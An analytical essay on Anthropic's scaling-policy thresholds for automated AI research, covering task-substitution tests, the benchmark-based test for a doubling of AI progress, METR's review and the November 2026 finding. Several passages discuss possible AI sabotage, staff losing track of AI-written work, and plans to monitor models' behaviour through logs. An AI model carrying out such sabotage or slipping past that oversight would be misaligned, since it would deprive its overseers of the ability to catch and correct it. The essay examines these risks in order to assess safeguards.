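A job consists of many tasks, and AI has to be good enough at all of them before it can replace the person. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, a first attempt by the research group Epoch AI to list the tasks involved in AI research at a frontier company, has more than sixty, in six categories. No junior researcher does them all. Suppose the job consists of 30 of them, and AI masters one more each month. AI would do half the tasks after 15 months and nine-tenths after 27, but would reach the threshold only after 30. If the last task took three years longer, AI would reach the threshold three years later, however fast research had become in the meantime.

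Doubts about individual tasks accumulate in the same way. An assessor who is 95% sure that AI can do each of the 30 tasks, with independent doubts about each, should put the chance that it can do all of them at only 21%. In practice the chance is higher because the doubts overlap, since a model that can manage one long and ambiguous task can probably manage others. Still, an assessor could be nearly certain about each task and correctly answer "unlikely" to Anthropic's survey question.

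The job also changes as AI takes it over, until junior researchers spend their days on the tasks AI still does badly. If "the work of an entry-level researcher" means the work such a person does at the time of the assessment, then each task AI masters drops out of the definition. AI could then meet the test only when junior researchers had nothing left to do.

Anthropic's definition did not specify a year. Someone answering the survey could have been thinking of the job as it was before AI agents, in February 2026, or three months later. Anthropic found that some of the five people it contacted had been considering a different threshold from the one it meant. A dated definition, such as the work of a researcher hired in March 2025, would have kept the job used in the test the same. But after a few years, nobody would have done that job recently enough to compare it with what AI does.

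If AI does four-fifths of what junior researchers used to do, a laboratory can also reorganise, giving the rest to senior staff and no longer hiring juniors. The junior job would then disappear without any model having met the test. Anthropic's survey could not have detected this because the question was about a drop-in replacement, meaning a model that takes over all of a junior researcher's existing duties.

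### The case for waiting for the last tasks

There is a serious argument that a test should concentrate on the tasks people still do. In its February report, Anthropic considered AI sabotage very unlikely if the models could not reliably carry out complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work. It considered sabotage highly plausible if AI routinely did important technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do. On this view, control depends on whether somebody can still notice that something is wrong and stop it, so a laboratory where AI writes nearly all the code and people check it carefully may be safer than one where AI writes half the code and nobody checks it.

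AI R&D-4 suited that concern fairly well. Its main new safeguard was an argument about misaligned models, which becomes more important as people do less of the work. Because the test referred to the most junior researchers, it could have triggered while senior researchers were still there to supervise, earlier than a test that required AI to replace an entire research staff.

The last tasks to be automated may also limit the speed of research. If so, progress will not accelerate much until AI can do them, and a test that is triggered only then would be only slightly late. METR's scenario is dangerous only if a few people can direct far more research than they do today.

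But people can keep a task and still lose control of it. Anthropic's staff, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated it and to analyse the results. In the system card, Anthropic judged that this had posed no significant risk because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals in the model, but it warned that teams might come to accept code changes they did not fully understand. A researcher who approves such changes still has a job, so a substitution test would not count her as replaced, even though her approval is no longer a safeguard. To measure control well, the test would have to assess how well people do their remaining tasks, which AI R&D-4 did not do.

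### Later evidence from whole research projects

After the automated tests saturated, researchers outside the companies began giving AI larger pieces of work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that common benchmarks leave out open-ended questions. The main alternative, submitting AI-written papers to blind peer review, depends on overworked reviewers whose verdicts vary a great deal by chance.

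*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) used a third method, called a shadow evaluation. It started with two good unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. AI agents received each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question.

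The study covers only two papers, and graders who have already answered a question themselves may judge other answers harshly. The tasks were also harder than the job described in AI R&D-4. Few companies expect a new recruit to answer the central question of a conference paper alone in six days, so a model could fail these tasks and still be able to replace an entry-level researcher. But as evidence about research as a whole, the result of Kirgis and colleagues looks much like an early form of METR's scenario, because the agents could carry out the work but still needed people to find the answer. An assessor testing whether those agents could do the whole job would have concluded that they could not, regardless of the engineering they completed unaided.

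## Anthropic's current threshold: doubling the rate of AI progress

Anthropic's current threshold can count the partial automation that its old one missed, because a speed-up can now trigger it even if every researcher still has a job. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It was still the latest version on 6 November, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

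### The wording

The threshold concerns AI that can do all the work of large, first-rate research teams, or "otherwise dramatically accelerate" it. It applies to fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research. It will consider the threshold met if it determines that either of these is true:

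- Its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive costs, "within a factor of 5".
- There is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress "for reasons that likely relate to the automation of AI R&D".

Anthropic's acceleration test has two conditions. First, the company must "observe or expect" progress in AI's aggregate capabilities at twice both the rate it would expect and "the fastest rate of extended progress" it has observed "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". Second, it must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", rather than to more staff, more computing power or general productivity, so that even greater acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

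A model that reaches the threshold counts as "highly capable". By then, Anthropic plans to have finished several ambitious security projects and to be logging all critical AI development work and checking the logs for problems. It also plans to have systematic tests for misalignment and a team that is better than outside bug hunters at finding ways around its safeguards. If a risk report on such a model is redacted too heavily for readers to judge its conclusions, Anthropic must get an outside review. The strictest commitment applies only when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Anthropic would then delay development and deployment as needed until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead.

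### Replacing the whole research staff

The substitution test is much harder to meet than the old test, which concerned only entry-level researchers. In the imaginary laboratory, AI would meet the substitution test only at 100% automation. Every difficulty with a whole-job test also applies more strongly, because the staff includes the people with the most judgement and experience.

The test refers to what models "would be able to" do, so Anthropic would not have to dismiss any staff before finding that AI had met it. But the condition on cost could delay that finding. If the research staff costs $1 billion a year, models that could do all its work for $5 billion would count, but models that needed $20 billion would not. If the cost then halved every year, AI would meet the threshold two years after it first became able to do the work. The condition makes sense for a test of how fast research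 could go, since nobody would run a research programme at twenty times the usual price for long, but it makes the test less useful as a warning about what the models can do.

If AI research is automated piece by piece, this test mainly serves as a backstop for a laboratory whose AI is so slow or whose chips are so scarce that even full automation would never double its rate of progress.

### What has to double

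In version 3.0, Anthropic described a doubling as compressing two years of "2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one. In April, it clarified in version 3.1 that this meant progress itself, not researchers' productivity, which makes the test considerably harder to meet. Cotra, who works at METR, estimates that researchers' labour would have to speed up about four- to ninefold to double overall progress. She thinks the figure may rise to around ten once the faster pace has lasted for several months, because the easy discoveries run out sooner and each new one takes more work. If she is right, a company will have changed drastically by the time it meets the test, even if it still employs all its researchers.

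The July revision also settled how to treat a case where new ideas become so hard to find that progress would slow down without AI, and automation only makes up the difference. AI would then be responsible for much of the progress, but the pace would look normal. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, even if AI made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. The table shows how the two comparisons work together, with the fastest past rate without significant help from AI set to 1.

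| Pace expected without AI | Speed-up from AI | Actual pace | Doubles both rates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2× | 2.0 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 2× | 1.6 | No, less than twice the past rate |
| 0.5 | 2× | 1.0 | No, progress has not accelerated |
| 0.5 | 4× | 2.0 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 1.4× | 2.1 | No, less than twice the expected rate |

In the last row, the company has bought so many chips that it would have beaten its old record without AI. Comparing its progress with the expected rate keeps the company from mistaking the effect of the chips for automation. But the comparison also raises the threshold as the company grows, since a company that could reach 1.5 without AI has to reach 3.0 with it.

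The third row matters most for piecemeal automation. AI could take over research tasks one by one for years without ever meeting the acceleration test, if each takeover only offset the growing difficulty of research. Anthropic defends the test by saying it wants to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which faster progress leads to still faster progress. If the forces slowing research continue to offset AI's contribution, there is a strong argument that the trend will continue.

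Doubling the rate of progress is a reasonable threshold for the worry that AI will outpace its safeguards, but it does not address the worry about who builds the next model. A laboratory where AI does 90% of the research depends on its models' honesty as much at the normal pace as at twice that pace. To cover the normal-pace case, Anthropic would have to use its separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which triggers when people rely heavily on models that could plausibly commit serious sabotage.

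The threshold also requires that further acceleration seem likely, which narrows the test. If automation doubled the pace of progress and a bottleneck then held it there, Anthropic could decide that the threshold was unmet. The company concedes in its log of changes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Which past to compare with

Because Anthropic compares progress with a fixed period in the past, the baseline cannot drift from one model to the next. The period must cover at least three model generations, so one unusually good release cannot set the baseline. However, Anthropic uses the fastest such period, which makes the baseline as high as its history allows.

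The hard part is deciding when that history ends. Version 3.0 specified the years 2018–2024, but version 3.4 specifies none, so whoever applies it has to judge when AI's contributions became significant. METR ended its baseline period in October 2025. By late 2025 AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code, but Amodei thought it had been making work only about 5% faster, so an assessor could defend either answer on whether its contributions were significant by then.

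The pace needed to meet the threshold depends on when the baseline period ends. If AI was already speeding up progress by 10% during that period, doubling the baseline rate requires 2.2 times the unaided pace. An earlier end date would remove this distortion but might leave out a period when people were making unusually fast progress without AI.

### How much proof the test requires

Two words should make the acceleration test trigger earlier than a strict measurement would. The first is "expect". If Anthropic saw its pace rising steadily towards the threshold, it could make the finding before its records showed a full year of doubled progress. But Anthropic does not specify how far ahead it should look or how confident it should be. Assessors could disagree, for example, about whether expecting a doubling within three years is enough, or whether it has to be expected within three months.

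The second is "plausible", which means Anthropic has to show only that automation could reasonably account for a substantial part of the doubling. A rule that required proof might never trigger, because nobody can rerun the past year without AI to see how much slower progress would have been. Tadepalli's estimate of AI's share of the recent acceleration, under 50%, and METR's, about 80%, could both meet the "plausible" standard.

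Even this low standard leaves room for argument, because progress can speed up without anyone putting in more effort. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes part of the recent acceleration to AI progress becoming easier to make, citing the gains from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as an example. If a new training method pays off while AI is taking over more tasks, both speed up progress at the same time. A company could then emphasise the training method if it wanted to avoid the trigger, or the automation if it wanted to be cautious.

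### How benchmark scores become a rate of progress

To apply the test, Anthropic needs a number for "aggregate capabilities". No single benchmark is enough, because one that separated the models of 2024 may be too easy for those of 2026, and every 2024 model would have scored close to zero on a benchmark that is useful in 2026. Anthropic therefore uses AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

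Epoch's index borrows a method from educational testing. Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. The model's predicted score on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half of it right. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, a model at 120 should score 12% and a model at 160 should score 88%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best fit all the known results together. Since models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks, old and new models end up on one scale even if they have no test in common.

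The next step is to plot each model's capability against its date and fit a line. The line's slope is the rate of progress in points per year. To measure acceleration, an analyst fits one line before a chosen date and another after it, then divides the second slope by the first. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did this for Anthropic with a break in October 2025 and got a ratio of about 1.9 in its main analysis. The later slope was about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before the break.

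The slope of AI progress is well suited to detecting piecemeal automation because it captures the combined effect of many small gains once they appear in the next models, and measuring it doesn't require asking staff how productive they feel.

However, the ratio is much less reliable than it looks, because an index point is not a fixed unit like a metre. Suppose three successive models, released a year apart, score 100, 110 and 130, so that the yearly gain doubles from 10 points to 20. If the benchmarks near the top of the scale are closer together in difficulty than the index assumes, the second gain might really be worth only 10 points, and progress would not have accelerated. Brinsa reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it assumed task difficulty was distributed, and that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A ratio of 1.1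 would mean almost no acceleration, while 2.9 would be far more than a doubling.

Anthropic defines a doubling as effective compute multiplying in one year by as much as it normally would in two. Equating this with a doubled AECI slope requires another assumption, that each AECI point corresponds to the same multiplication of effective compute across the whole scale.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 accounts for errors in each model's score but not for this choice. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had published earlier, to 1.9. An outsider who could see only released models would therefore have found a weaker acceleration.

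It is also hard to tell a lasting change in slope from a single jump. If models keep gaining 15 points a year but one gains an extra 10 at once, a line from the first model of that year to the last rises 25 points, about 1.7 times the old slope, although the underlying pace has not changed. This is a practical problem because Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new family of Anthropic models, scored well above the previous trend. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong refitted METR's points in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched them quite well. That fit would mean that progress has accelerated, but by clearly less than a doubling. METR's data do count against a jump with no change of slope afterwards, since the later internal models kept up the faster pace.

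The earlier line can also mislead, because Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025 that could make the later rise look larger than it is. To avoid this, the policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended period. Dividing the slope after October 2025 by the slope before it does not meet that requirement.

Finally, benchmarks mostly contain well-specified tasks that a computer or an expert can grade, so a rising slope may not reflect equal gains in open-ended research, where people seem to have kept most of their advantage. The slope also cannot show what caused it. AECI can help with the first condition of the acceleration test, but the company needs other evidence for the second, most of which only its own staff can see.

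### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic first applied the revised wording in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. The report covers the company's models as of 15 July, a week after the revision took effect. These models include Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable system, known only as Model 2, that Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release.

On the substitution test, Anthropic concluded that its models could not replace its research staff. It relied partly on the staff's own judgement and partly on CoBench, a new set of real problems from the company's past that people had solved. A model has to find the root cause of each problem, and Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could diagnose reliably. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace the staff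 would score about 85%.

CoBench uses actual work from Anthropic, which makes it better than the tests that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated. But it tests only diagnosis, which is one part of research, and a model could score 85% while still choosing its research questions badly. Anthropic also left out the easier problems, so the score doesn't measure the share of all diagnostic work a model can do. It is mainly useful for showing that models still often fail at diagnostic work that experienced staff have done.

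The staff's answers had become less reassuring since the February survey about Opus 4.6. By the summer, according to Mowshowitz, substantial numbers of engineers thought AI might fully replace junior employees within several months. This would have made it very hard to rule out AI R&D-4 under the old policy, but it had no formal consequence under the new one, which has no threshold for replacing junior staff. Mowshowitz agreed that the models could not replace everyone but thought it more useful to ask how far along they were.

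On the acceleration test, the report publicly found that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude by then wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production software. Anthropic also presented its AECI trend, in which the Opus models lay close to the line extrapolated from earlier progress and the Mythos models were several months ahead of it. Anthropic believed that AI had not caused the jump to Mythos, so even a large jump would not have counted towards the threshold.

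Mowshowitz found it hard to reconcile such a steady line with the acceleration he saw elsewhere. He tentatively wondered whether progress was getting harder to make, which would limit AI's contribution. If so, Anthropic was partly in the situation that its July revision had just excluded.

Model 2 also shows that an aggregate index can miss a gain that matters for research. It scored 12.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on CoBench but only about 1.5 points higher on AECI, a gain Mowshowitz equates with roughly a month of progress. He suspects that Anthropic built it for internal work and did not bother to give it many general skills. A model that is mainly better at research would barely raise the index when it first appeared, and its effect would show up only months later, in the models it helped to build.

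Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as low, partly because it reasoned that a doubling would not itself be the danger. It is most worried about a transition in which each round of automation speeds up the next, until effective compute grows by a factor of a thousand to ten billion within a year. The report describes the doubling threshold as "a potential early warning, rather than evidence that the threat has already materialized".

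How early a doubling would give warning depends on the normal rate of progress. Anthropic fears a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in one year. At the ninefold annual growth that its policy uses as an example, that range equals about 3.1 to 10.5 years of normal progress, so a doubling would come well before the danger. But Anthropic's old policy estimated normal growth at 35-fold a year, which compounds to slightly over a thousandfold in two years. On that estimate, a doubling would already be at the lower end of the range, and the warning would come at the same time as the danger.

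The description also does not fit well with the threshold's role in the policy. Anthropic ties its most demanding plans for automated research to this threshold and has no lower one that would start preparations sooner. Mowshowitz judged that the company was not close to completing all the safeguards it planned to have in place by the time the threshold was reached.

### METR's review

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Anthropic had given METR a private version of the risk report and a large amount of unpublished data, but kept the right to redact non-public information. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

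The policy does not use the phrase "early warning threshold", but METR almost certainly means the doubling test, because Anthropic's risk report calls that test a potential early warning. METR could therefore accept both statements without contradiction, since the July models might have doubled the pace of progress and still be far from the runaway acceleration that would make a catastrophe likely.

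METR's doubt came largely from Anthropic's own figures. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate of the speed-up in the private version of the report was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR also calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

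This criticism is well founded. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is compatible with an estimate of 1.97, but most readers would assume the estimate was well below 2. The available methods can't distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, since changing one assumption about task difficulty can move an estimate based on AECI by more than 1. Anthropic had a reason to lean towards "no", since it thought its central estimate was probably too high. The public version left out both that reason and the admission that pointed towards "yes".

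The dispute is partly about the burden of proof. Under its old policy, Anthropic had to treat a threshold as reached unless it could show that this was unlikely. A central estimate just below two, with an admission that the true figure might plausibly be higher, would have failed that standard. Under the current policy, the threshold takes effect only if Anthropic determines that AI has met it, so the same uncertainty leaves it untriggered. The word "plausible" in that policy applies only to the cause of a doubling, not to whether the doubling has happened.

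The word "expect" could have made up for this. Anthropic's estimate was already close to two, and its models were doing more of the research every month, so it had good grounds to expect to cross the threshold soon. If "expect" covers the next few months, Anthropic could have made the finding in August. If it only means inferring the present rate from incomplete evidence, the verdict was defensible. Anthropic decides which meaning applies, since its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve each risk report.

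A finding in August would have had limited effects. It would have made an outside review compulsory if the redactions were heavy enough, but METR was already conducting one voluntarily. The lack of a finding mainly meant a delay for everyone else, because METR's review appeared nearly four months after the date the risk report covered. Until then, the public knew only that the speed-up was significant and less than twofold. By October, METR's separate assessment inside the company put the pace at about double, and the finding that the threshold had been met followed in November.

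## How the doubling threshold came to be declared met in November 2026

Anthropic announced in the prospectus for its share sale that it had met the doubling threshold, one day after publishing its judgement that its newest model had not. The announcement was the third version of a paragraph in the prospectus. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions.

In a filing on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November it added that it had already failed to notice one until afterwards. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. METR published its assessment of the company on 5 November.

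In the 9 November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to being able to replace the research staff. The next day, Anthropic filed its second amendment. It had now determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current ones. It also deleted the sentence about current models. Two days later, Zinner found no announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

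The system card concerns one model and the amendment concerns the pace of the whole company's research, so Anthropic could consistently believe both. It is less clear what changed in the eight days between the amendments. METR published its report in that time, but Anthropic must already have known the conclusions, because it had checked the text for confidential information before publication. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

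### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, for a total equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes METR's fuller list of the data, which includes measurements from both main stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts of a future model's results. METR called this access unprecedented, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

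METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticised redactions.

Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is that AECI, Anthropic's index of benchmark results, rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the scores gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

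Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate fell to 1.4, well short of a doubling, when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make a comparison with them misleading.

Readers cannot check most of the remaining evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose any removals. METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. This is a serious argument for withholding a method that makes research faster, because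 publishing it would hasten the danger that the threshold is meant to warn of. The argument is less persuasive for a forecast of Anthropic's own pace, which would do little to help a rival match it.

Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the removed evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. But METR writes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. So full publication might not have settled the dispute.

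One reason to trust METR's judgement is that the result surprised its own team, who had not expected substantial acceleration. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and thinks the people who were had been wrong before. He points out that Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more six weeks earlier, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

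### What the wide interval means for timing

At its old pace, Anthropic gained about 15 AECI points a year. At 1.5 times that pace, it would gain about 23 a year and still be well short of its doubling threshold. At 2.8 times, it would gain about 43 a year and would have passed the threshold some time ago. If a safeguard took a year to build, the company would meanwhile make a year and a half of progress at the old rate in the first case and nearly three years' worth in the second. After a full year of scores, METR could not clearly tell the two cases apart.

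Waiting for more data would narrow the margin of error only slowly. The error in a fitted slope is roughly inversely proportional to the length of the period to the power 1.5, because a longer period includes more models and spreads them over more time. Suppose the true pace is 2.2 times the old one. To show that it is more than double, METR would have to divide its present margin of error by about 2.5, which would take about 22 months of scores instead of 12. By then Anthropic would have made as much progress as it would have made in four years at the old pace. The wait would probably be longer in practice, because new models cannot reduce the part of the error that comes from the years before October 2025.

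The scores may also become less informative. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated and that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

Gradual automation makes the doubling even harder to date, because a straight line fitted to a year of scores gives only the average pace. Suppose Anthropic's pace rose steadily from its old level in October 2025 to 2.8 times that level a year later. The line's slope would be 1.9 times the old one, matching METR's estimate, but the pace would have doubled around May 2026. If the pace had instead jumped to 1.9 times the old level in October 2025 and stayed there, it would not have doubled. With so few models and such noisy scores, the two histories look much alike.

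dprkay, the commenter who refitted METR's points, leans towards a gradual rise, with an acceleration of about 1.5 for much of 2026 that reached about 2 only recently. This would fit METR's view that the July models might plausibly have crossed the threshold. That view is weaker than it sounds, however. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers, at METR as well as at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

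### Separating AI's part from other causes

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. The public part of its reasoning works by eliminating other causes. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute and was confident that their growth had not accelerated, so faster scaling of training runs did not seem to explain the change. It also had headcount data and the opinions of the staff it interviewed. It thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, but that AI was the main reason the faster pace had continued. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this last conclusion. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's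 part.

#### Compute for experiments

A company uses chips to test ideas as well as to train the models it releases. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli objects that it did not rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his post, details his calculation, which uses Greenblatt's formula with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute. If AI multiplies the researchers' output and the company increases experiment compute by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to experiment compute, leaving 20% for everything else.

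Comments from Anthropic's staff support the idea that experiments had become more important. One researcher told METR that the only remaining bottlenecks were ideas and compute, not code. Another described being able to try ten ideas at once and see which worked.

However, Tadepalli's argument depends mainly on what a sensible company would do, not on a record of what Anthropic did. It assumes that each additional chip costs the same as the last. If chips become more expensive as the company diverts them from training or paying customers, it will move fewer to experiments, and AI deserves more of the credit. By his own numbers, AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling. A planned check of how Anthropic divided its compute between safety work and improving capabilities might have provided some evidence, but Anthropic dropped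 it midway through METR's visit.

The two percentages also partly measure different things. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips because AI had given them more ideas to test, then Anthropic would have provided fewer chips without AI, and the full 80% depends on AI. Tadepalli's lower figure is more useful to a regulator who wants to know how much a limit on chips would slow research.

#### Hiring and a new training method

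Hiring is another possible cause. By dprkay's count, METR's report quotes 11 researchers, of whom one named hiring as the biggest factor and another named it as one of the two biggest. A third favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted. But Anthropic was hiring during the baseline period too, so new staff can explain an acceleration only if the company began to add them faster or use them better. Davidson accepts METR's finding but allows that a significant speed-up in hiring or experiment compute would weaken the lessons he draws from it.

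The pseudonymous LessWrong commenter nostalgebraist (2024) offers a more specific rival explanation in a late addition to a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Progress at the frontier roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which they train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. But only OpenAI sped up then. Anthropic's pace held steady until late 2025, when it rose by a similar amount. Each company therefore doubled its pace once, and Anthropic may have benefited from the same training method a year later than OpenAI. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

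METR's account is compatible with part of this, since it allows for other causes in late 2025. Explaining why the pace stayed high is harder. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's pace also stayed roughly constant after its break, without much help from agents. If one new training method could keep OpenAI at twice its old pace, a year of fast progress at Anthropic is not in itself good evidence of automation. METR may have seen conclusive evidence that it could not publish.

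#### Whether staff have become fast enough

Another way to check for a doubling is to ask whether AI has sped up researchers enough to produce one. Cotra estimates that this would take about a tenfold speed-up, which is close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up from internal models that Anthropic's staff have informally reported.

Such reports deserve little weight alone, given how badly the developers in METR's 2025 experiment misjudged their own speed. The figures in them are also far above Kwa's estimate of about 2.5, which he derived from Anthropic's code output in the second quarter of 2026. His estimate covers an earlier period, weaker models and only the benefit of coding agents. But if it was roughly right, AI could not have doubled Anthropic's progress by the summer on Cotra's reckoning. In that case, either the benefit to researchers grew severalfold in the following months, or something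 else caused a good part of the acceleration.

#### Why the share matters to the threshold

Even 44% might well satisfy the policy's condition on causes. But progress must also be double the rate that Anthropic would expect without AI, and the other causes raise that rate.

Suppose progress is now exactly twice as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2 times the old rate, so Anthropic would have to reach 2.4 times the old rate to double it. If AI is responsible for only 44% of the increase, the pace without it would have been about 1.56 times the old rate, and Anthropic would have to reach about 3.1 times. The 3.1 figure would be lower if Anthropic would not have bought the additional chips without AI.

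Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed the threshold. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, and she described the test as a comparison with the fastest past rate before AI contributed much. She is probably close to right on that comparison. If the test also includes the expected rate, METR's central estimates put Anthropic somewhat short of the threshold, although 2.4 is well within the range METR considered possible. These estimates are at least consistent with Anthropic's decision to base its finding on future models.

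### A finding based on future models

Zinner defends the use of expectations because a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place. Anthropic described much of its evidence as "derived from lagging indicators". If the company had waited for a clear trend, its safety decisions would have addressed a situation that had already passed.

The timing of Anthropic's finding is the best argument that the threshold worked for piecemeal automation. The company's researchers still had their jobs, no model was close to replacing them and, by the company's own measure, Claude led only about a quarter of the work. The substitution test in the same policy would have given no warning at that stage. The acceleration test gave a warning before, in Anthropic's judgement, any released model had met that test.

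If the estimate of 1.5 for the acceleration is right, Anthropic detected the doubling well in advance, but if the estimate of 2.8 is right, the finding probably came at least half a year late. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because Anthropic has admitted that it noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards.

Another company with the same evidence could have decided not to declare the threshold met, citing the estimate of 1.4, the disagreement about causes, or its own judgement that its newest model fell short. It could also have said that it expected a doubling eventually but not soon, since Anthropic's policy sets no limit on how far ahead to look. Outsiders would have had no way to object, and they are hardly better able to check the finding that Anthropic did make. They can at least argue about METR's estimate, which includes a published graph of scores. But the evidence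 Anthropic removed includes the forecasts, so outsiders can't tell whether the finding was based on a strong forecast or a cautious guess.

The company's situation probably also influenced the decision. Under the old policy that Williams and Freund describe, a finding that the threshold had been met could have been very burdensome. Under the current one, it mostly confirmed plans that Anthropic had already announced. The prospectus gave Anthropic another reason to disclose the doubling. American law makes a company liable for misleading the people who buy its shares, so leaving the doubling out would have been awkward. A safety framework carries no comparable liability to investors.

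Anthropic may also have benefited from the finding. Investors could take faster research as good news. Brinsa reports that when Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September, he named AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern. A formal finding strengthened his case. A company with no share sale ahead of it, no public campaign for a slowdown, and a policy that required more of it once the threshold was met would have had much less reason to make the finding, though this doesn't mean that Anthropic made it in bad faith.

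### Which duties followed

The finding triggered a set of plans that Anthropic had tied to the threshold. The most distinctive is to log all critical AI development work, which the company calls "eyes on everything". AI would search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by Anthropic's employees and its own models. The logging responds to Anthropic's warning to investors that, as Claude speeds up the work, people may lose track of parts of it and become unable to understand or control them.

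The finding also makes the rest of those plans due, including the security projects, the misalignment tests and the in-house search for ways around safeguards. Anthropic is to describe its progress on them in its risk reports.

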